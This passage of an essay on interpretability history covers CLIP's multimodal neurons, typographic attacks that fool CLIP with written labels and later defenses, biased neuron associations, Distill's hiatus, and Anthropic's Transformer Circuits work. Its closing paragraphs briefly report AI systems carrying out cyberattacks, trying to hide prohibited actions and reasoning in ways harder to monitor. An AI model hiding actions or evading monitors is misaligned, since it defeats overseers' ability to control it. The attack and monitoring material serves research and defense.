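The trend is clear, but the judgements were noisy. With 100 training levels, the four scores ranged from 4% to 53%. The judges weren't told how many levels an agent had seen, but they could partly guess it from the graphs, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. The experiment can't separate diversity from the ability to handle new levels, because the two rose together. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

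"Understanding RL Vision" includes a result that complicates its hypothesis that diverse training data leads to interpretable features. Feature visualization had worked well on InceptionV1, but it produced only clouds of colour beyond the agent's first layer, so the paper had to rely on examples from the game. Retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork made the images more diverse but did not improve the visualizations. The paper suggests that the agent can still win the game with simple visual shortcuts, such as looking for a small configuration of pixels. If so, diversity matters only when the network must handle it to succeed at the task.

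### How CLIP learns

CLIP's training data were far more diverse. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers of equal length. Training raises the cosine similarity between the lists for a picture and its own caption, and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

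Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two other captions. The program divides these similarities by a number called the temperature, initially 0.07, and applies softmax to get probabilities of 77%, 18% and 4%. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each picture and of the right picture for each caption. The real batches had 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible pairings.

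CLIP can classify pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Captions mention people, places, moods and brands, and pictures on the internet often contain writing. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov then found a neuron that responded to Spider-Man in photographs, in comics and in writing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes many more such neurons. All of them are in the part of CLIP that processes images, so they respond to text only as it appears in a picture.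 Most of the work used RN50x4, a ResNet that needs about four times as much computation as a ResNet-50.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compared neurons in CLIP with one that Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005, which they had found using electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. That neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to the costumed hero, spiders, drawings of either, and the word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

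The team first described each neuron using its feature visualization, its dataset examples and the English words that activated it most when written as pictures. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported that Goh said most of CLIP's neurons showed signs of being multimodal. That is a different claim, because a neuron can be interpretable without responding to both pictures and words.

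The team sorted the neurons by hand into families, including religions, holidays, art styles, brands and fictional universes. Some neurons count repeated objects. Others detect fragments of spelling such as "-ing", perhaps to help with words the model can't fully read. The article examines three families closely:

- **People.** Only a few people have their own neuron, and combinations of neurons represent the rest. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model the team examined.
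- **Emotions.** There are dozens of these neurons. The one for happiness responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", and the one for surprise responds even when most of the face is hidden.
- **Regions.** These respond to place names, buildings, local scripts, clothing and the most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map.

To estimate the number of region neurons, the team checked the five words that activated each neuron most. All five were explicitly geographical for 64 of RN50x4's neurons, or 2.5%. Allowing for words such as "hockey" in a Canada neuron raised the estimate to about 4%, and a looser definition raised it to 8%.

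### Labelling the whole range

The team also examined some neurons across their whole range of activations, as it had for curve detector 3b:379. Cammarata again labelled pictures without seeing the activations, more than 1,500 in all.

About 650 of the pictures were for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of those that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures with lower activations included people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Pictures about black and gay rights pushed the neuron's activation strongly below zero. The original set contained only four of these, so the team checked 20 more from an image search, which gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations.

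The strongest activations of an East Africa neuron came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. A description based only on the top pictures would have missed this. Examining pictures at different activation strengths still doesn't show how many relevant pictures fail to activate a neuron.

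A visualization of another African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers had to look up. It is the name of a South African television drama. This is a very modest example of microscope AI, which means learning about the world by looking inside a model.

### Faceted feature visualization

A neuron that responds to a face, a name and a flag is hard to show in one picture. Ordinary feature visualization may mix them together or show only one. The diversity term from 2017 can separate them, but the researcher has no say in which ones appear. Goh, building on a method of Olah's, developed a way to choose a theme, or facet, such as text, faces or architecture:

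1. Collect pictures of the theme, such as faces.
2. Train a linear probe on an earlier layer's activations to tell them from ordinary pictures. Its weights, w, describe the theme.
3. Optimize a picture to activate the neuron, with an added reward for parts of the theme that also help to activate the neuron.

If g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer and f computes the neuron's activation from them, the program maximizes:

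f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Suppose a hypothetical neuron computes 2 × letters + 2 × eyes and ignores paper texture. A probe for text might have weights of +1 for letters, −1 for eyes and +1 for paper. The gradient is (2, 2, 0), so the added reward is 2 × letters − 2 × eyes. The total is then 4 × letters, so the program draws only letters. If the reward were simply wᵀg(x), the total would be 3 × letters + eyes + paper, and the picture would also contain paper, which has no effect on the neuron.

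The team found that including the gradient gave far better pictures, though it judged them by eye. The method also makes it easier for researchers to see what they hope to see, since one who asks for a face is more likely to get one. The team had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and didn't understand why.

### How the neurons combine

Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe on CLIP's last layer to see how the model's neurons could identify an ImageNet category. The probe used an average of only three neurons per category. The correct category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but surprisingly good for so few weights. Some neurons supported whole groups of categories, such as birds, dogs or string instruments. These groups roughly matched the hierarchy that ImageNet's categories come from, although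 CLIP had never received that hierarchy in training.

A caption can play the same part as a probe. If x is the list of neuron activations for a picture and t is the text encoder's output, the match between them is approximately:

xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

For a fixed caption, Wt is a list with one weight for each neuron. The team used captions such as "I am feeling jealous" to see which neurons each emotion word relied on. Jealousy combined a neuron for success with one for grumpiness, and boredom combined relaxation with grumpiness. The formula ignores where things are in the picture, so the team checked it by raising the activation of the top neuron for each word while CLIP processed a blank image. The match with the emotion word rose as predicted. The published combinations are tidier than the raw ones because the researchers had removed neurons that responded to pairs of letters or words.

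### Objects with written labels

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else might fool the model. Radford suggested testing this, and Chelsea Voss carried out much of the work. The team called the technique a typographic attack. It needs only a pen and paper, whereas most adversarial examples must be computed.

To measure the effect, the team put eight copies of a word at fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the model switched to the intended category. Adding the word "pizza" to one photograph reduced the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. The most successful attacks worked 97% of the time. The table shows four results for linear probes.

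| Text added | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

OpenAI found the "$$$" attack by looking at the neurons. It described a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and used the string to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. Like the baseball and the whale in the activation atlases, this was a correct prediction from a neuron's behaviour. But the team had searched for words that worked well, so the effects in the table are larger than an arbitrary label would produce.

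They also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while the word spells a different colour. The mismatch makes people slower and more prone to mistakes. CLIP can't take more time, and its error rate was very high. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale. On a white background, CLIP chose the ink colour 16.7% of the time and the written word 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds it chose the ink colour only 2.35% of the time, and changing the wording of the question hardly helped.

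### Harmful associations

Because a multimodal neuron can respond to related concepts, such as Spider-Man and spiders, it can also associate a group of people with a crime. OpenAI reported a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In the captions about emotions, "accepted" drew on a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" on one for overweight people, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture.

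To check that such links weren't limited to single neurons, Goh and colleagues compared whole lists of activations. They showed CLIP pictures of written words and subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words, because all pictures of black text on white otherwise produce similar activations. After this subtraction, "terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest they found for any word that didn't contain "terror".

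These tests show the model's associations but don't establish how a product built on it would behave. Goh and colleagues pointed out that a neuron for a sensitive subject can be useful, for example by helping a model match a hateful picture with a caption that rejects it. OpenAI expected many of the biases to remain after further training, and hoped that examining neurons would help people find problems they hadn't yet thought to test for.

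### Does the parallel with the brain hold?

The 2005 recordings revived an old idea, the "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, scientists still dispute the significance of the recordings and now consider the grandmother cell outdated. Goh and colleagues didn't claim to have found one. Their neurons also respond to related things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron fires weakly for Michelle Obama. The researchers were wary even of the term "concept neuron", which some neuroscientists use, and preferred to compare their neurons to the topics that language models learn from text.

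The human cells also differ from CLIP's neurons in their link to memory. Quiroga had described them as the point where visual information becomes "conceptual memory-related information", and this link is a large part of what made them interesting. CLIP's image encoder keeps nothing from one picture to the next. The Distill article omits the reference to memory from the quotation in its main text, because memory was less relevant to its subject, and gives the full version in a note. The parallel describes well what the two kinds of neuron respond to, but it is weak evidence that they do the same job.

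### Are single neurons the right unit?

OpenAI itself gave a counterexample. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron and no sensible combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that represented it. Other neurons had several meanings. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, as if it had first responded to the similar spellings and then to everything associated with each name. The team called such neurons "conjoined" but couldn't rule out coincidence.

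Later studies mostly support the claim that the neurons respond to specific words and ideas. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) examined 512 neurons in the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50. An earlier automatic tool had labelled 168 of them simply "text", but many of these responded to one particular word or to text on one subject, such as video games.

Later work gives less support to the neuron as the unit of explanation. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied the last layer of a larger ResNet version of CLIP. Each neuron there affects the output through several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the picture. If a neuron had one meaning for the output, a single direction should describe its whole effect. Replacing every neuron's effect with its best single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy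 from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using one direction for each pair of a neuron and a head did not lower accuracy. One pair that included a butterfly neuron responded most to butterflies on clothing. The pairs also often had more than one meaning.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a vision transformer version of CLIP. Each neuron had a significant effect, through later attention heads, on fewer than 2% of pictures. When they described those effects in words, they found that single neurons combined unrelated things, such as ships and cars. They used these overlaps to generate pictures that fooled the model.

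Features learned by sparse autoencoders are another possible unit of analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored a CLIP vision transformer's original units and autoencoder features by how similar the pictures activating each one were. The best original units scored 0.01, and the best autoencoder features scored from 0.57 to 1.00. People comparing sets of pictures agreed with the score 79% of the time. These results are little evidence about the neurons of 2021, because the original units were coordinates of the transformer's residual stream, the running total of its layers' outputs, rather than neurons in a ResNet. The score may also underrate multimodal neurons, because it measures similarity with DINOv2, a vision model that probably represents a photograph of a spider very differently from the written word "spider".

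### The label weakness up to 2026

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how written labels affect models outside the laboratory. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 objects, placing each object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, first with the writing covered and then with it visible.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
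|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.76% | 36.61% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

OpenAI's two CLIP models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually answered according to the note. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points. With the writing visible, one design scored anywhere from 68% to 92%, depending on its training data. Both LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder in the second row, and the larger language model made up for much of that encoder's weakness.

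Researchers have tried several ways to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes earlier methods that transform CLIP's output, retrain the model on labelled objects or add a learned token before each category name. More recently, researchers have looked for the parts of the network that process written text in images.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained linear probes on every layer of several CLIP vision transformers. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers, just after a few attention heads that concentrate on text. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to the text and switched them off one by one. They kept only the changes that improved accuracy on labelled pictures,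 and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1%. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads improved accuracy on labelled ImageNet pictures by up to 22 points. Turning the same heads' attention towards the text made the attacks more effective, which is good evidence that these heads make the models vulnerable.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues reported a way to find such heads without labelled categories. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head and looked for features that responded to pictures with little in common except writing. Moving those heads' attention away from the picture improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered it by up to 1% on ordinary pictures. A second version does this only when a head is unusually active, so pictures without text are almost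 unaffected.

Goh and colleagues had attributed typographic attacks to neurons that respond to both a thing and its name. The newer results suggest that, at least in vision transformers, reading and object recognition stay largely separate until the later layers, and that the ability to read can be removed with little damage to the model's other abilities. The two accounts are compatible if attention heads supply the words and later units combine them with the picture, but nobody has traced that path in the ResNet where the Spider-Man neuron was found.

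## The end of the thread and Distill's hiatus, 2021

Olah, who led the Circuits thread, left OpenAI when fewer than half of the thread's articles had come out. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, one of its vice presidents, was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, probably with more research and less product development. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers listed others who had left. Olah and Jack Clark had announced their departures on Twitter. Commenters added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, and later, based on LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell.

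The project became the AI company Anthropic. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* names Olah and Catherine Olsson among the former OpenAI employees who founded it. Anthropic announced $124 million of funding in May 2021. The same day, the *Financial Times* reported that the split from OpenAI followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, citing two people familiar with the split. Neither account mentions interpretability as a cause.

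The Clarity team did not move as a group. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) mentions a project he started at OpenAI on using language models to explain neurons; the results were published in 2023. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Shan Carter was at Anthropic by April 2024, when he, Olah and others wrote a hiring notice in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

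Five of the thread's nine articles appeared after OpenAI's announcement, ending with *Branch Specialization* and *Weight Banding* in April 2021. Several drafts had existed since mid-2020, so the authors were probably mostly finishing old work.

Much of what the team had planned never appeared in the thread. Distill had introduced *Curve Detectors* as the first of three articles about that family of neurons, but only *Curve Circuits* followed. The thread's page still promises more articles and comments from experts. *Zoom In* had promised a fuller analysis of the dog-head circuit, including edits to its weights, and overviews of every feature the team understood. The dog-head analysis never appeared, and the only overview covers the first five layers. The missing analysis is the greater loss, because it would have tested the team's account of a circuit deeper in the network as carefully as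 the curve articles tested one near the input.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus and warned that they might extend it indefinitely. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement. Papers already under review could still come out, and authors could add to existing threads. That September the journal published two introductions to graph neural networks, which were its last new articles.

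The editors no longer believed that a journal could win recognition for unusual work. They thought open-minded institutions took a good interactive article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones did not, even when a journal had published it. They had also come to think that the main obstacles for authors were the effort such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required, rather than the lack of a venue.

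The first of these claims is an impression. The editors gave no figures on hiring or grants, and they didn't compare authors who published in Distill with authors who put similar work on their own sites. The claim about effort has better support. For some early articles, editors spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams and prose, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. The journal's output also stayed small. In its permanent identifiers, the August 2018 editorial is number 13 and the hiatus statement is number 31, so Distill published 17 pieces between them in almost three years, counting each thread as one.

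The editors had officially ended mentoring in 2018, but in 2021 they wrote that every article still needed significant work from them. This help came too late, since an author who submits a finished draft has already settled its structure. The old conflict between coaching authors and judging them also remained. Some editors had contributed so much that the authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but would have disqualified them from judging the paper. If a colleague took over the decision, Distill would still have one more article with an editor among its authors.

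Critics already saw articles by Distill's own editors as a kind of corruption. The editors answered that few people both cared about this style of explanation and had practised it for years, so the same people naturally wrote for the journal and ran it. Some had become editors only after publishing there. An editor at arm's length decided whether to publish each of these papers. The editors also suspected that for every critic there were many satisfied readers who said nothing.

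Popularity doesn't answer a complaint about independence, and in such a small community an editor at arm's length may still be a friend or a future co-author. But Kent Anderson's 2018 version of the complaint was based on who the authors were, and he did not identify a weak paper that had been accepted because an editor wrote it. The best-documented effect of the complaint is that the editors, by their account, avoided publishing several of their own articles that they thought readers would have found valuable.

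Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals, such as mentoring people whose papers they might have to reject, and standards that nobody could meet in their spare time. Review became about as slow as at an ordinary journal. The editors worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage someone else from starting a better journal, and that people were citing it as a model for publishing that its founders had given up. They considered looking for successors but decided they would rather preserve the journal's distinctive character than hand it over.

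### The case for keeping a journal

The editors conceded that peer review has several benefits. Journals can catch errors, save people from reading poor papers and give feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask. They can also make rival groups respond to one another's criticism, and anonymous review may make decisions fairer. But the editors doubted that routine review achieved this efficiently, since most papers have only a handful of readers, often the same people who are asked to review them. They preferred to concentrate reviewers on important or disputed papers. In Distill's published debates, reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" because their comments counted as contributions in their own right.

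For most other papers, the editors favoured self-publication after an informal round of comments from colleagues. This is quicker, and authors have a strong incentive to organise it well. It is also the arrangement least likely to include a hostile reader, because authors choose whom to ask.

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* shows that a free online journal run by researchers can last. It began as Leslie Pack Kaelbling's plan to put papers on the early web at no charge. In Schölkopf (2021), *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, one of its chief editors recalled joining in 2000. He wrote five months after Distill stopped, and his journal continued after he left. But its papers take a conventional form, so nobody has to teach authors to design and program diagrams. This suggests that Distill's editors were right about the effort involved but perhaps too pessimistic about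 journals in general.

One proposal for reviving Distill called for at least two full-time editors with a shared vision, on the grounds that part-time editors who delegate to junior staff would burn out again. Money for salaries might have helped by dealing with the overload, but the journal would still have had to decide whether the person who improves an article should also judge it, and to recruit people with the rare skills that its editors already had trouble finding.

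### One circuit per article

Distill described short papers on single circuits or small families of features as the natural unit of publication for this research. The thread did speed up publication, producing nine articles in 13 months. It also allowed a study of just ten curve neurons, which would have been an odd subject for a machine learning conference. But the format shaped the writing of that study more than the experiments, because the team had done much of the research on curves before deciding how to divide it up.

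A paper about one circuit doesn't have to report how common such circuits are. This mattered for superposition, the most influential idea in *Zoom In*, which the article introduced with the example of cars stored among dogs. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit in 2019 and thought that later neurons read the car back out from the combination of dog neurons. In 2026, Cammarata wrote that they had misinterpreted it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that the car feature was just one ingredient of ordinary, more general detectors. It was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

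Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's first meaning extends to related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

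Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and other evidence points the other way. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn superposition when features are sparse, and in 2026 Turner and colleagues traced misleading weights in a one-layer language model to superposition. Both findings could be true of those models even if the car circuit is not an example of superposition. Cammarata documents that the original claim about InceptionV1 rested on a single case. The idea that the thread encouraged this is an inference. A conference paper could have made the same mistake, though a reviewer might have asked how many circuits the team had searched.

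### Open weights and absent critics

Distill guarded against selective examples mainly by letting readers look for themselves. Readers could use Microscope, the notebooks and the clickable catalogue of early vision to find counterexamples that the authors had left out, which they couldn't do with a printed figure.

InceptionV1's weights were public throughout, so anyone could have checked whether later neurons recovered the car feature from the car circuit. Even so, the correction took six years and came from one of the people who had found the circuit. Gorton's additions to the curve family took four years to appear and needed a new method. Checking a circuit takes almost as much skill as finding it, and few readers had opened the notebooks.

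The thread was also supposed to include critical comments from neighbouring fields. Its index lists nine articles and no separate comments, though two neuroscientists did respond to *Branch Specialization*. Distill's readers had written this kind of criticism in the 2019 debate on adversarial examples, but in that case they were responding to one surprising paper with a clear claim to dispute. A catalogue of a thousand neurons is harder to criticise, which may be part of the reason so few people tried.

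Much of the criticism was published outside Distill. Leavitt and Morcos wrote theirs as a separate paper, and the user studies of feature visualization by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues went to machine learning conferences. Distill's rule against publishing substantially the same work twice also kept its own authors away from conference reviewers, who tend to ask for baselines. That may be why the early articles judged so many improvements by eye. The format did allow measurement, and *Understanding RL Vision* and *Weight Banding* both report controlled experiments, though Distill's rules didn't require them.

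The contribution statements had a clearer but smaller effect. They credit work such as building software, which is easy to overlook in an ordinary author list, and they let readers trace who had which idea. There is no sign that they changed what the team found.

### Pictures and statistics

Articles that depended on pictures could have drawn researchers toward features that look good. The evidence for this is mixed. In the user study by Borowski and colleagues, the channels that the 2017 authors had singled out were not unusually easy to read. But the thread dealt at length with curves and edges, which make clear diagrams, and published very little on the late layers, where the neurons seemed jumbled. Early layers are also easier to study, so appearance may not have been the reason for this focus.

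In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) defended relying on pictures, arguing that a young field doesn't yet know which numbers to trust. Their example was Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spreads and correlation that look very different on a graph. On their own team, summary statistics had similarly made a new training method look promising until someone inspected the features. They compared interactive displays to the glassware that early chemists made for themselves because the standard tools could not handle the material.

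Instead of statistical significance, they proposed the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to have come from chance or from the instrument. One example they gave was the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They argued that such a pattern is convincing even if cherry-picked, just as Robert Hooke's drawing of cells showed something real no matter how many dull things he had looked at first. They also admitted that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work, and that some saliency maps look structured only because the photograph is.

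Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take nearly the opposite view. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had made so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. Similarly, if a researcher checks 10,000 neurons for a property that none of them has, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 100 neurons will appear to have it. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against other specific explanations of what the network might be computing.

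The curve weights would probably hold up under this treatment, since random weights don't form arcs that rotate with the neurons' orientations. The car circuit is the harder case for Olah and Jermyn. Everyone accepts that the car neuron connects to the dog neurons, but people disagree about what those connections do, and a striking pattern can't settle that. *Zoom In* needed the kind of test that Méloux and colleagues ask for, with the rival explanation written down beforehand. The car feature might be hidden in the dog neurons for later use, or it might help build a broader detector. Someone could then have looked for the later neurons that only the first explanation predicts.

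### The Transformer Circuits Thread

In December 2021, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic opened a website for research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, they would previously have submitted the work to Distill. Because the journal was on hiatus, they followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had used Distill's open-source template to publish his papers as separate websites. When Distill's editors announced the hiatus, they had recommended either this approach or submitting to VISxAI, the visualization workshop where Olah had presented the circuits work in 2019.

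The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came with exercises, two software tools and a set of talks. A forum post titled *Transformer Circuits* announced the site of the same name and recommended the talks as a way into the research. The site's *Transformer Circuit Videos* warns viewers that the thinking in the videos is very rough and that errors are very possible. From 2023 the team also published collections of short notes, which Anthropic asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

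This solved a problem that Distill's editors had raised in 2018 but not addressed: high standards might lead researchers to hold back early results. The format was still in use in October 2026, when Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved way of reading out the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. The note is three paragraphs long and links to code, a longer post and an interactive demonstration.

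Transformer Circuits is less independent than Distill was. Distill's advice to authors described the journal as neutral ground, where people from several institutions could publish together without one of them getting most of the credit. In the hiatus statement, the editors acknowledged that this was valuable and suggested one-off websites as a substitute. Transformer Circuits is instead a continuing site that carries Anthropic's name, and Anthropic's researchers write most of it. Nobody now complains that the editors publish their own work, because the site is a company's research page and isn't presented as a journal. But readers also have less assurance that someone outside the company has approved the work.

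Anthropic's team also came to make up much of the field. By April 2024, research on circuits was known as mechanistic interpretability, and the team estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time jobs, 17 of them on the team itself.

Distill never resumed. Its home page now lists its years of operation as 2016 to 2021 and describes the hiatus as indefinite, but still advertises the $10,000 prizes.

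### What became of full reverse engineering

In 2020 Olah challenged the field to understand one network completely. For some years after he left OpenAI, this remained the long-term aim at Anthropic, but for language models instead of InceptionV1. In a 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

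Other groups were already setting less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team would choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on them.

Some researchers kept the larger aim but changed the kind of network they studied. Gao and colleagues train models with few nonzero weights, and hope to scale this up to a moderate-sized model that people can fully interpret. They suggest that understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

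Jacob Hilton, who had led the study of the CoinRun agent, turned instead to tiny networks. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. His colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they failed to do the same for one with 432 despite substantial effort. The Clarity team's curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the team left thousands of its small weights unexplained, so the two groups mean different things by understanding. Hilton thinks the field has spent too much time partly understanding very complicated models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

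Cammarata is more hopeful than he was in 2021. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He and his colleagues also made preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, they estimated that about 90% of the cases they examined had one main job and that 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations, the same difficulty the team had met with curve detector 3b:379. Knowing what each neuron responds to would complete only the first part of the 2020 programme, since the weights would still need explaining. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks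 with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

A few weeks later, on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's own team had moved over the past year from trying to explain networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become urgent. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide prohibited actions, and researchers needed to work out why.

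This is close to the auditing that Olah described in 2019 as the main safety use of interpretability. He expected then that it would come from turning a network into something like readable code. Lindsey's team instead translates a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models. Lindsey wrote that the tools are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.
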